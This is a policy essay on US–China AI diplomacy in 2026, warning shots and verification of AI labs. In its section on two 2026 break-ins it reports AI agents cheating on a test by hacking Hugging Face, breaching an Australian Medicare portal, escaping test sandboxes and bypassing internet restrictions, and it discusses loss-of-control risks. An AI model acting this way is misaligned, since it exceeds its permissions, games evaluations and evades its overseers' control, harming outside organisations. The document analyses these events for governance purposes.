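In November 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping, the Chinese leader, agreed that people must make any decision to use nuclear weapons. Two years later President Trump and Xi reached a broader understanding on military AI. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report on that understanding, also mentioned the 2024 pledge.

The pledge addresses the danger that a machine in Stanislav Petrov's place might have passed on the false alarm of September 1983 as real. Both countries would suffer from such a mistake, and both leaders said so to each other, so it meets the definition of a shared danger. But the pledge required little of either government, since neither had to give up a weapon or let anyone check how it handles launch orders.

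### One dialogue with two names

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026. The two sides kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global Times, 2026) reported that China's commerce ministry described the meeting four days later as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Officials from the two countries had discussed AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, but the 2026 meeting was led by Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng, who also lead the trade talks.

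Trump and Xi approved the plan at their summit in Washington that week. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official announcements. The White House wrote that the countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be in November. Both governments said the dialogue would cover risks and benefits, and both promised a channel for reporting incidents.

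The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". According to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, a Chinese spokesperson was more guarded, saying that Beijing attached importance to the American position and respected the American wording. The Chinese government kept writing "AI". The term itself matters little, but Washington had announced an agreement that Beijing only partly confirmed, and the same thing happened again in November.

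An incident channel could be useful even between governments that distrust each other. If an AI system from an American company broke into a Chinese network without orders, Beijing would have to decide whether Washington had sent it. A quick warning might prevent retaliation. Yet the announcements left out most of what the channel would need to work. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out that they did not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. The 1986 convention on reactor accidents at least specified what governments had to report.

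### What happened in November

In a speech in New York on 10 November, Bessent set out what Washington wanted from the next round of talks. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange would fall well short of inspection, because each government could describe its tests without letting the other see a model or the laboratory that built it.

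The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the session for 27 November. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri, writing for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, still treated it as upcoming. It is unclear whether the session took place, and neither government is known to have announced a result by early December.

The clearest claim of progress followed the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would extend the 2024 pledge from nuclear weapons to other large operations.

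VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. In the Chinese account reported by Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Centrum.cz found no limits on military systems in the Chinese foreign ministry's version. Xi may well have agreed to what Bessent described, but until Beijing says so, the understanding rests on one American official's summary.

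The meaning of Trump and Xi's understanding on military AI is also unsettled. A commander might approve an entire operation in advance and let AI choose the targets, or might have to confirm every strike, and both arrangements involve a human. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor compliance.

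Their armed forces have made steadier progress on preventing older kinds of accident. Defence officials held two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington in early November, and a maritime group met in Shanghai later that month to discuss unsafe encounters. A memorandum on preventing accidents was still unfinished, partly because American officials disagreed about it, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Trump, Xi and the Russian leader Vladimir Putin issued a joint statement in Shenzhen that covered nuclear risk reduction, but the newspaper does not list AI among the statement's subjects.

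### Trump's case against slowing down

Before the September summit, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but he wanted "to leave it exactly where it is", and that China did too. At the White House, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI development under human control, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi had neither called for a slowdown nor endorsed leaving everything alone.

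Trump sounded more worried at a White House press conference on 20 November. He said the technology "may be too super" and announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would help China win the race, and noted that he was under pressure at home over a series of technology outages.

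He still held to that argument. In Shenzhen the same week, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation" and described AI as "almost completely good", though he also said that "we have to be careful". At the press conference where he announced the guardrails, he said that "whoever wins SI wins". According to Frudd's article *Bessent* (The Epoch Times, 2026), he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety regulations, but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

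These statements are consistent with some concern about AI, but Trump would accept regulation only if it left the American lead and its commercial value intact. Reagan set a similar limit at Reykjavik, where he was ready to give up every ballistic missile but not SDI.

### What Chinese officials mean by human control

Xi's phrase can cover several worries. An official who wants AI "under human control" may be worried about missile strikes that no officer has approved, companies releasing AI without state control, or an AI system that might one day escape its operators. Only the last is what many AI researchers mean by "loss of control".

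The *AI Safety Governance Framework*, published by a Chinese national standards committee in September 2024, is more explicit than Xi's speeches. It lists the risk that future AI systems could acquire resources by themselves, copy themselves and try to take control from humans. So the idea had entered official Chinese documents well before the 2026 talks. But the framework is guidance, and a standards committee can list a risk that the top leadership gives little weight.

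Chinese officials also talk about safety as part of a wider argument with Washington. In an editorial on 12 November, the state-run newspaper China Daily agreed that dialogue could help control the risks and said the two countries should guard against misuse. It also accused the United States of promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China, and told Washington not to turn technical questions into political ones. The editorial was probably both a sincere call for cooperation and part of a campaign against export controls.

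Almost all the evidence of how the American and Chinese governments see AI danger comes from what they say and do in public. For 1986, historians have notes of closed Politburo meetings, but no one outside the two governments can yet read what Trump and Xi tell their advisers about AI. This makes it hard to judge whether either leader is afraid of AI or is only being diplomatic at a summit.

### Four fears, and whose they are

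Officials in both countries use the word "risk" for dangers that would push policy in different directions.

| Fear | American statements | Chinese statements | Type of fear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing the race | Bessent says the United States "must stay ahead" | The commerce ministry says American rules aim to suppress China's AI | Fear of the rival |
| Misuse by third parties | Bessent says AI-based attacks come from Chinese models | China Daily says both countries should guard against misuse | Could be shared, but Washington blames the rival |
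| Accidents | Bessent wants prompt warnings and no misunderstandings | The State Council agreed to the incident channel | Closest to a shared danger |
| Loss of control | Trump says AI "may be too super" | Xi wants AI always under human control, and the 2024 framework describes losing it | Could be shared, but neither leader has described the threat in detail |

The race between the two countries has affected policy the most. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted China's remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. Trump said after the meeting that he wanted China to get only "older chips" and could accept selling it none.

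On 1 December a spokesperson for China's commerce ministry called these rules an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to the Hong Kong news site HK01. The same day in Washington, Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, said the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China" and that he thought the Chinese understood this. The ministry's statement suggests that many of them do not. A government that thinks the other wants to hold it back has reason to see a safety proposal as another attempt to do so.

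Neither government wants criminals or terrorists to have better weapons, so misuse by such groups ought to be easier to treat as a common problem. But when Bessent talked about AI-based attacks, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence was for American laboratories to stay at the frontier, which made a danger from third parties a reason to win the race. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that Beijing was meanwhile courting other countries with open-source AI. Anyone can download such models and run them beyond their developer's control, so a serious agreement on misuse would probably affect something China sees as an advantage.

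Accidents are a more promising basis for shared fear. An unplanned attack by an AI system could harm either country, and the victim might mistake it for a deliberate one. Andropov raised this danger of miscalculation in 1983. The two governments have agreed that warnings would help, but they have not yet had to agree on who is at fault when an accident happens.

The risk of losing control of AI would be the strongest basis for an agreement if both leaders believed it was real, because a country that lost control of its own system would be in danger even if it were ahead of its rival. Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins assumes instead that the leading country will be able to use what it builds.

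### Scientists, companies and the public

Many scientists express this fear much more plainly than either government. In Beijing in March 2024, researchers from China and the West, including Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University and the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, agreed on red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The researchers spoke only for themselves, but their statement shows that experts from both sides can describe the danger in the same words.

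The largest survey of AI researchers supports the same conclusion, though less certainly. In the autumn of 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences and in leading journals about the long-term effects of advanced AI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10 percent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The respondents came from many countries, so the result does not show what Chinese researchers alone think, let alone officials.

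Some company leaders share the worry. On 22 November 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine humanity keeping control of an AI system a thousand times smarter than people, according to VOA. He wanted companies to build technology that gave people more autonomy, and did not conclude that they should stop. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, cited his essay when she called for pausing advanced AI development and banning superintelligence. Her view is far from the administration's, and a treaty would have to satisfy Congress as well as the president.

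Public opinion differs between the countries. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It found that 51 percent were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15 percent of the 1,013 US-based AI experts it questioned separately. The experts' answers don't necessarily contradict the survey of researchers, which asked a different question. A person can be excited about AI in daily life and still think that it has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster.

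The Ipsos *AI Monitor* surveyed more than 23,000 adults in 32 countries in the spring of 2024. Among Chinese respondents, 83 percent agreed that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of American respondents. Ipsos recruits its respondents online, and in China they are more urban and better educated than the population as a whole. The question is also a poor measure of fear, because it was about products rather than catastrophe. Still, the results suggest that Chinese leaders face less public pressure to restrain AI than American leaders do.

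All three surveys are older than the AI incidents of 2026, which may have changed people's minds.

### Do their interests overlap?

Those who think there is enough common ground for an agreement can point to how quickly the two governments moved in the autumn of 2026. Within two months, a president who had wanted to leave AI alone talked about joint guardrails, and a Treasury secretary known for his hard line on China spoke of shared risks. Abiri suggested that the dialogue next cover what developers must do before releasing a system. Both governments could start on that without settling their dispute over chips, since each could impose the same duties on its own companies.

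The Stockholm agreement gives this view some support, because the Soviet Union and the United States reached it while still competing in almost every other way.

Sceptics answer that China is behind and would gain from any pause that bound the United States. Trump may have had this in mind when he told reporters in September that "they" wanted to stop American progress because the United States was far ahead of China. It is unclear from Al Bayan's account whether he meant Chinese leaders or critics at home. If he meant Chinese leaders, he was contradicting his own claim that China wanted to leave AI where it was. Caspar Weinberger made a similar charge against Gorbachev's disarmament plan in 1986.

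Weinberger was partly right, but that did not make Gorbachev's offer insincere. A government that is behind in a technology has a selfish reason to want limits on it, but may also fear it. Chinese leaders could show that their motives are not only selfish by accepting limits that hurt China too, such as tests that Chinese developers must pass before releasing an open model. Beijing has not publicly offered any concession on AI as large as Gorbachev's on the Oka missile.

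The same suspicion applies to American behaviour. Washington proposed an exchange on testing and kept chip controls off the agenda, so China would be talking about safety while the United States went on limiting China's computing power. Bessent sees no contradiction because he regards military restraint and the AI race as separate matters, but Chinese officials have good reason to connect them.

Another objection is that arms control does not suit AI at all. Missiles are physical objects with one main use, and two governments can agree to destroy a whole class of them. An AI system that writes commercial software may also be able to attack a network, and a copy fits on a few disks. A satellite or an inspector at the gate also cannot see whether a human approved a military decision. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the understanding reached in Shenzhen,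 but he told VOA that there were still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors might start or prolong a war. Without such scenarios, negotiators would struggle to decide what to prohibit.

This objection is strong against a ban on AI weapons but weaker against other agreements. Governments can warn each other about accidents without checking every computer. American export controls are also based on the assumption that the most advanced AI depends on large numbers of scarce chips. If that is correct, inspectors could count the chips, although this would not reveal what a company was doing with them.

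The sceptics are right that fear of the rival currently influences both governments more than fear of AI does. Washington tightened its chip rules in the same week that the presidents met, and nothing either side agreed to in Shenzhen would slow its own programme. But both governments do worry about accidents, and that shared concern is enough for a working alert channel. Before agreeing to anything that needed outsiders inside a laboratory, both leaders would have to believe that they could win the race and still lose control of what they had built. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, their fourth meeting of the year.

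## Whether an AI warning shot could lead states to accept inspectors

By December 2026 the American and Chinese governments had agreed to warn each other about AI incidents, but neither had offered to let the other's officers into its laboratories. Some observers think only a disaster would make them go further. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that AI mistakes would go on costing lives "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". Even after such an error, governments may do much less than admit inspectors.

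### From an incident to an inspector

The argument that a warning shot would lead states to accept inspectors has five steps. An AI system does serious harm. Investigators establish that AI caused it. The public becomes alarmed about AI in general, not only about one product or company. Governments conclude that they need limits on AI that bind other countries as well as their own. Because they don't trust each other to keep to the limits, they admit inspectors.

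Politicians find it hard to justify strict rules against a danger that nobody has seen. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an incident makes this easier because they can respond to a failure that has already happened. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), a study of global AI governance, points out that states founded the League of Nations and the United Nations only after world wars. It also notes that governments have struggled to act together on climate change even though scientists largely agree about it, and that scientists agree much less about AI.

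Inspectors can be unlikely even if each step toward them is probable. Suppose an incident has happened, and each of the four remaining steps has a 60 percent chance of following from the one before. The chance of getting inspectors is then 0.6⁴, or about 13 percent. If better preparation raised one of those steps to 90 percent, the total would rise to about 19 percent. These numbers are invented, and in reality a terrible accident would make several steps more likely at once.

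Public alarm depends on more than the size of the harm. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, compares two cyberattacks that did not involve AI. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, and few people outside the security profession remember it. In 2021 criminals locked the billing systems of Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel supplier. The company shut its pipeline, and drivers queued to panic-buy petrol. The second attack was technically simpler and damaged no equipment, but many more people felt its effects. The essay also warns that people get used to harm that grows gradually, so a long series of worsening incidents might never cause the alarm that a single shock would.

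Alarm can also lead to more AI development. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the website of the superintelligence book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes a hypothetical case in which a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might respond that the world now needs better AI to defend against pandemics. Both this page and the LessWrong essay support a halt to AI development, and the warning that a useful disaster may never come helps their case for governments to act now. Still, companies already make the defence argument. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, has said that the abilities attackers misuse also make Claude crucial for cyber defence.

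Another LessWrong post, *Warning Shots: A Theory*, argues that leaders might act without any incident. Uncontrolled AI would threaten them personally, unlike most past disasters, so they might treat it as seriously as a possible war. The post suggests nuclear weapons as the best comparison. Governments recognized that danger quickly, but the Soviet Union and the United States then took about forty years to admit each other's arms inspectors.

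### Five conditions from earlier disasters

Past crises suggest five conditions that make an international agreement more likely after a shock:

1. An institution already exists that has technical experts and can bring governments together.
2. The cause of the harm is clear.
3. The harm crosses borders.
4. The main governments have political reasons to cooperate.
5. Somebody has a workable solution ready.

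The accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, met few of them. On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, which operators made worse, partly melted a reactor's core. Very little radioactive material escaped, but around 140,000 people left their homes. American regulators changed how they trained operators and planned for emergencies, and the nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect its own plants. Other governments sent observers and studied the American reports, but they saw the accident as a failure of American regulation that the United States could correct without a treaty. In 1982 the IAEA began sending teams to review power stations, but only when the host government asked, as the Soviet government later did for the Rovno station.

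The Fukushima accident of 2011 suggests that even a severe disaster may not produce a treaty. It received the highest rating on the international scale for nuclear accidents, as Chernobyl had. The IAEA was ready to act, and nobody doubted where the radiation came from, but governments adopted only a non-binding action plan. Wind carried most of the radioactive material out over the Pacific, so neighbouring countries suffered little. The conventions adopted after Chernobyl already covered warnings and emergency help, so the need for a new treaty was less obvious.

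| Event | Harm in other countries | International result | New right for foreign inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | None | Voluntary safety reviews | None |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | Widespread | Two binding conventions within five months | None |
| Fukushima, 2011 | Slight | A non-binding action plan | None |
| Covid-19, from 2020 | Worldwide | A pandemic agreement in 2025, without the United States | None |

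Covid-19 harmed every country, yet more than three years of negotiation produced only a weak agreement. The World Health Organization already existed, but the American and Chinese governments quarrelled over where the virus had come from. A dispute over the cause of an AI disaster could hinder agreement in the same way.

The five conditions were drawn in hindsight from a few famous cases, and they overlap, so they are a rough guide at best. Any agreement also counts as a success under them, even one without inspections. Chernobyl met all five, but the IAEA conventions that followed gave nobody a right to inspect. The Stockholm agreement and the INF Treaty did bring inspectors, but no single disaster of this kind led to either. The conditions are therefore more useful for predicting whether governments will sign an agreement than whether they will open secret sites. For governments to open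 those sites, Coe and Vaynman argue, the agreement must also be worth the secrets it exposes.

### Two break-ins in 2026

In June and July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke into other organizations' computers. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task on its own, for example by browsing the web and writing code. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing internally hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They were trying to cheat on a test of their cybersecurity skills, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the research group Redwood Research documented the incident.

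The other break-in was into a government system. On 19 June an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from an Australian health institute. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from emails that an Australian minister released in November. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of test and training runs. The company notified the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an inbox for tips from the public. Staff noticed the email a day and a half later, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after it was sent.

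OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent read patients' records. The harm was small, but the delay in reporting the breach matters for any plan that depends on attribution. After Chernobyl, Swedish monitors detected the radiation within two days, and the Soviet government had to explain it. No Australian instrument detected the agent, and the government learned of the breach 83 days later from the company responsible, which chose to disclose it. Companies hold the best evidence of such incidents but also have the most to lose by publishing it.

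### What followed by December

The companies responded before any new law was passed, deciding for themselves when to stop and resume training. OpenAI reported in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks in August and kept its largest planned run on hold until the 28th. Anthropic, whose own models had escaped from sealed test environments and entered the systems of outside organizations, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused riskier training for several weeks. OpenAI halted training of its most capable models in September after another agent got past its internet restrictions, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

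They also promised to admit "embedded evaluators", independent experts who work inside a company with roughly the access of an employee. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why they might be needed. Outside testers had usually examined only the finished model shortly before release, but the Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it hopes to do such work itself, but the point about timing is correct.

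Anthropic began giving a METR team this access in October. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see more than the public and publish their conclusions. OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

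In arms control terms, these evaluators come by invitation, and the host company has a good deal of control over them. Anthropic pays one of them, the consulting firm Accenture, for its work and also runs a joint business with it. Tom's Guide reported that a group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that the effort might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or if companies ignored their findings.

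In late September the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other large AI companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House that committed them to outside auditors or evaluators. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, was also investigating the industry. That investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, according to Axios's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026), so the incident cannot have caused it.

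Australia went further towards binding rules. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) reported that a parliamentary committee advised the prime minister in October to place independent experts inside leading AI companies. UA.News, citing The Guardian, reported that the government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider a criminal offence for developers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. On 10 November the government announced that companies developing the most advanced AI would have to report incidents promptly, allow independent evaluation of their models, and answer to a new regulator. Parliament had not yet passed a law.

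Most of the laboratories concerned are abroad, and the committee's final report was cautious about this. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the committee wanted evaluators to have "employee-like access" but suggested that companies training their models overseas could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. Australia's legislators did not insist on sending Australian inspectors to California, even though the country had suffered a breach by an AI whose maker came from a close ally.

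No government appears to have accepted foreign inspectors in its AI laboratories by December. As described in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the US–China dialogue does not require either side to admit the other's inspectors.

This outcome fits the five conditions fairly well. The cause was clear once OpenAI had admitted it, and the harm had crossed a border. But AI has no counterpart to the IAEA. *Architecture Without an Architect?* notes that Britain and the United States renamed the safety institutes they had founded after a 2023 summit, and that many participants compared the 2025 summit to a trade show. The American president also opposed global regulation. Embedded evaluators were the solution people had ready, and companies and the Australian government adopted them.

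Nikolai Ryzhkov reacted similarly to Chernobyl in 1986, when he wanted Soviet inspectors to have an absolute right to enter Soviet nuclear plants. An accident at home can make leaders distrust their own experts without making them trust foreigners. But neither of the 2026 break-ins is known to have injured anyone, so they cannot show how governments would react to an AI accident that killed hundreds of people.

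### An accident that harms both countries

Imagine an American company is training an agent to manage electricity grids. The agent escapes from its test network and spreads through software that American and Chinese power companies both use. This causes an unintended four-day blackout in cities in both countries, and several hundred people die.

Such an accident meets more of the conditions than anything that happened in 2026, but both governments must first believe that it was an accident. METR has proposed that outsiders who investigate AI incidents should read the agent's transcripts, interview employees and study the training that may have encouraged the behaviour. Chinese investigators would want the same access, but that would mean letting Chinese officials inspect an American laboratory before anyone had negotiated an agreement to allow it. Washington could instead have independent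 experts examine the records and publish a detailed account, though it would have to act fast because two days of silence would make it look guilty. Soviet specialists persuaded many Western experts with a detailed account at Vienna in August 1986.

After a warning shot, officials might ban experimental agents from power grids and punish the company responsible, but leave the rest of the industry alone. Chinese leaders might also decide that American laboratories are reckless and their own are not. They would then want inspectors in the United States but see no reason to accept them in China.

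Even if both governments become more afraid, they could still refuse inspectors, because under the rule from the INF case a government accepts them only when the harm avoided exceeds the secrets lost. In an example with invented numbers, each government believes before the accident that there is a 2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would do it 100 units of harm. Inspectors would halve that chance, preventing 1 unit of harm on average, but would expose secrets worth 4 units. After the accident each government raises its estimate to 10 percent, so inspectors would prevent 5 units of harm on average and be worth accepting.

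But the governments could make a simpler agreement to report accidents and help each other recover. This would cut the chance from 10 percent to 8 percent and reveal almost nothing.

| Invented case | Harm avoided | Secrets lost | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors, before the accident | 1 | 4 | −3 |
| Inspectors, after the accident | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Warnings and help, after the accident | 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

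Both governments would choose an agreement on warnings and help, although they would have accepted inspectors if that were the only option. With that agreement in place, inspectors would halve the remaining 8 percent and save 4 units, which would only equal the burden of admitting them. Governments made similar choices in 1963, when they banned only the nuclear tests that needed no inspectors, and again after Chernobyl. For leaders to go beyond the easier agreement, the accident would have to convince them that warnings come too late to help, for instance because an escaped agent cannot be recalled.

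### An accident that looks like an attack

Suppose a criminal gang in a third country uses a Chinese AI model that anyone can download for free, and loses control of an agent built on it. The agent cuts power at several American ports during a dispute over Taiwan. Investigators find that an agent built on the Chinese model caused the outage, but nobody in Washington knows that a gang lost control of it.

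In this scenario, investigators correctly identify the model, but this leads them to blame the wrong people. Beijing would deny responsibility, but it would also do so if it were guilty. It could offer to open the developer's records, which a guilty government would be reluctant to do. But the records would show only how the company trained the model, not what someone outside the company later did with a copy. So even full access might not clear China, and during a crisis its leaders would expect American investigators to look for military secrets.

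Suspicion would also affect how each side interpreted the other's precautions. Soviet air units went on alert around Able Archer. If Chinese forces raised their readiness because they feared American retaliation, Washington might take it as proof that the blackout was the start of a Chinese attack.

The public would be alarmed, but mainly about China. *Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* predicts that in a case like this people would be angry at the foreign rival, and few would think about the technology. Congress would probably demand tighter chip controls and faster work on military AI. An American request for inspection would sound like an accusation, and Chinese officials would have little reason to grant it.

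An AI warning shot might lead two governments to accept inspectors later, if the truth emerged and both saw how close they had come to war by mistake. The Stockholm agreement, with its inspectors, came nearly three years after Able Archer. But those inspectors had to look for tanks, which they could count from a road or a helicopter, while an inspector could not tell by looking whether an AI agent was following orders.

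*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists as an open research question how warning shots from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, differ from warning shots that upset relations between states. The two imagined blackouts suggest that the difference is whom people blame, since the physical damage could be identical. A government's first public explanation may therefore matter a great deal, because people tend to keep the first plausible account they hear.

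Better tracking before an incident would help investigators distinguish the two. In *Q&A* (2026), researchers at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, describe its proposal for monitoring signs that people are losing control of AI and reporting them to policymakers. The results could settle an argument between the two governments only if both trusted them.

### What inspectors would check

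If governments decided to limit AI, inspectors would need something to measure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The treaty would halt, possibly for decades, progress towards AI that outperforms people at every mental task. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states and govern the agreement through an executive council.

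The treaty would limit AI training by the number of arithmetic operations used. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations, require companies to get approval and accept monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about four times the permitted maximum. They chose a low limit because nobody knows how much computing makes AI dangerous, and because methods improve each year, letting developers do more with the same amount of computing.

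A rough calculation suggests that inspectors might have to find clusters as small as a hundred chips. If one chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, a run of 10²⁴ operations needs a billion seconds of chip time. A thousand chips could finish it in under 12 days, and a hundred chips in about 116. Satellites can detect a giant data centre by its buildings and power supply, but a hundred chips would fit in an ordinary office block.

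National technical means would therefore not be enough. Scher and colleagues propose that governments first locate existing chips, using company reports, sales records, electricity consumption, intelligence and whistleblowers. Monitors would track new chips from the few factories that make them. They would then check how the chips were being used, starting with whether they were running existing models or training new ones. Inspectors could also make challenge inspections, similar to the suspect-site visits that the United States originally wanted in the INF Treaty.

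The treaty would also restrict research on methods that lead towards superintelligence. Inspectors could not detect new ideas by counting chips, so they would interview researchers. The INF Treaty's inspectors did not have to find out what ideas Soviet engineers were working on.

### What else inspectors would learn

Scher and colleagues concede that verification could leak sensitive information and that the treaty would give up the American lead in AI. They accept both because they think the alternative could be human extinction. A government that thought extinction much less likely would give more weight to protecting its secrets.

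Daley says that laboratories, businesses, intelligence agencies and armed forces may all use the same cluster of chips, so a monitor checking one training run could learn secrets about work that no treaty covers.

| What inspectors check | What they might also learn |
|---|---|
| The number and location of chips | How fast the country could expand its computing in a crisis |
| How chips are connected and how heavily they run | Bottlenecks, and which sites do national security work |
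| The training run itself | A company's most valuable methods |
| Researchers' current projects | Ideas that the laboratory has not published |

Engineers hope to avoid some of this with chips that produce cryptographic proof of how much training they have done without revealing how they did it. Daley doubts the chips would remove the problem. A long series of harmless-looking reports could show a rival how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if the rival combined them with satellite images and hiring records. Governments would also have to worry about what future AI might deduce from data inspectors had stored years earlier.

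Daley expects a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors may see. The other side becomes less sure that it would catch cheating, and opponents of the agreement use that doubt to demand more access, which makes the first government more afraid of spying. Better monitoring technology can make an agreement harder to reach by adding to this fear. Daley proposes that both sides test in advance exactly what each monitoring method reveals, and that the inspected country be allowed to audit what the inspectors collected. These measures have not been proven to work against a hostile state's intelligence service.

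Monitoring methods take time to test, and a crisis might not allow enough of it. An international group of scientists spent two decades working out how to detect nuclear explosions before governments used its methods in the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI monitors would need their methods much sooner. American and Chinese scientists could start testing methods together before either government agrees to any limits. After an accident, negotiators would then have options beyond an agreement to warn each other.

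Daley considers a smaller bargain more plausible than a ban. Each country would declare its largest training runs in advance and let the other monitor them, without having to stop. He thinks even this could work only if both governments expected the race to continue without a decisive winner. A government that expected a short lead to bring lasting dominance would have no reason to give its rival advance notice. The first imagined blackout might weaken that expectation, because a leading company would have publicly lost control of its own system. The second would probably strengthen it, because each government would see a powerful weapon that it must not let the other perfect first.
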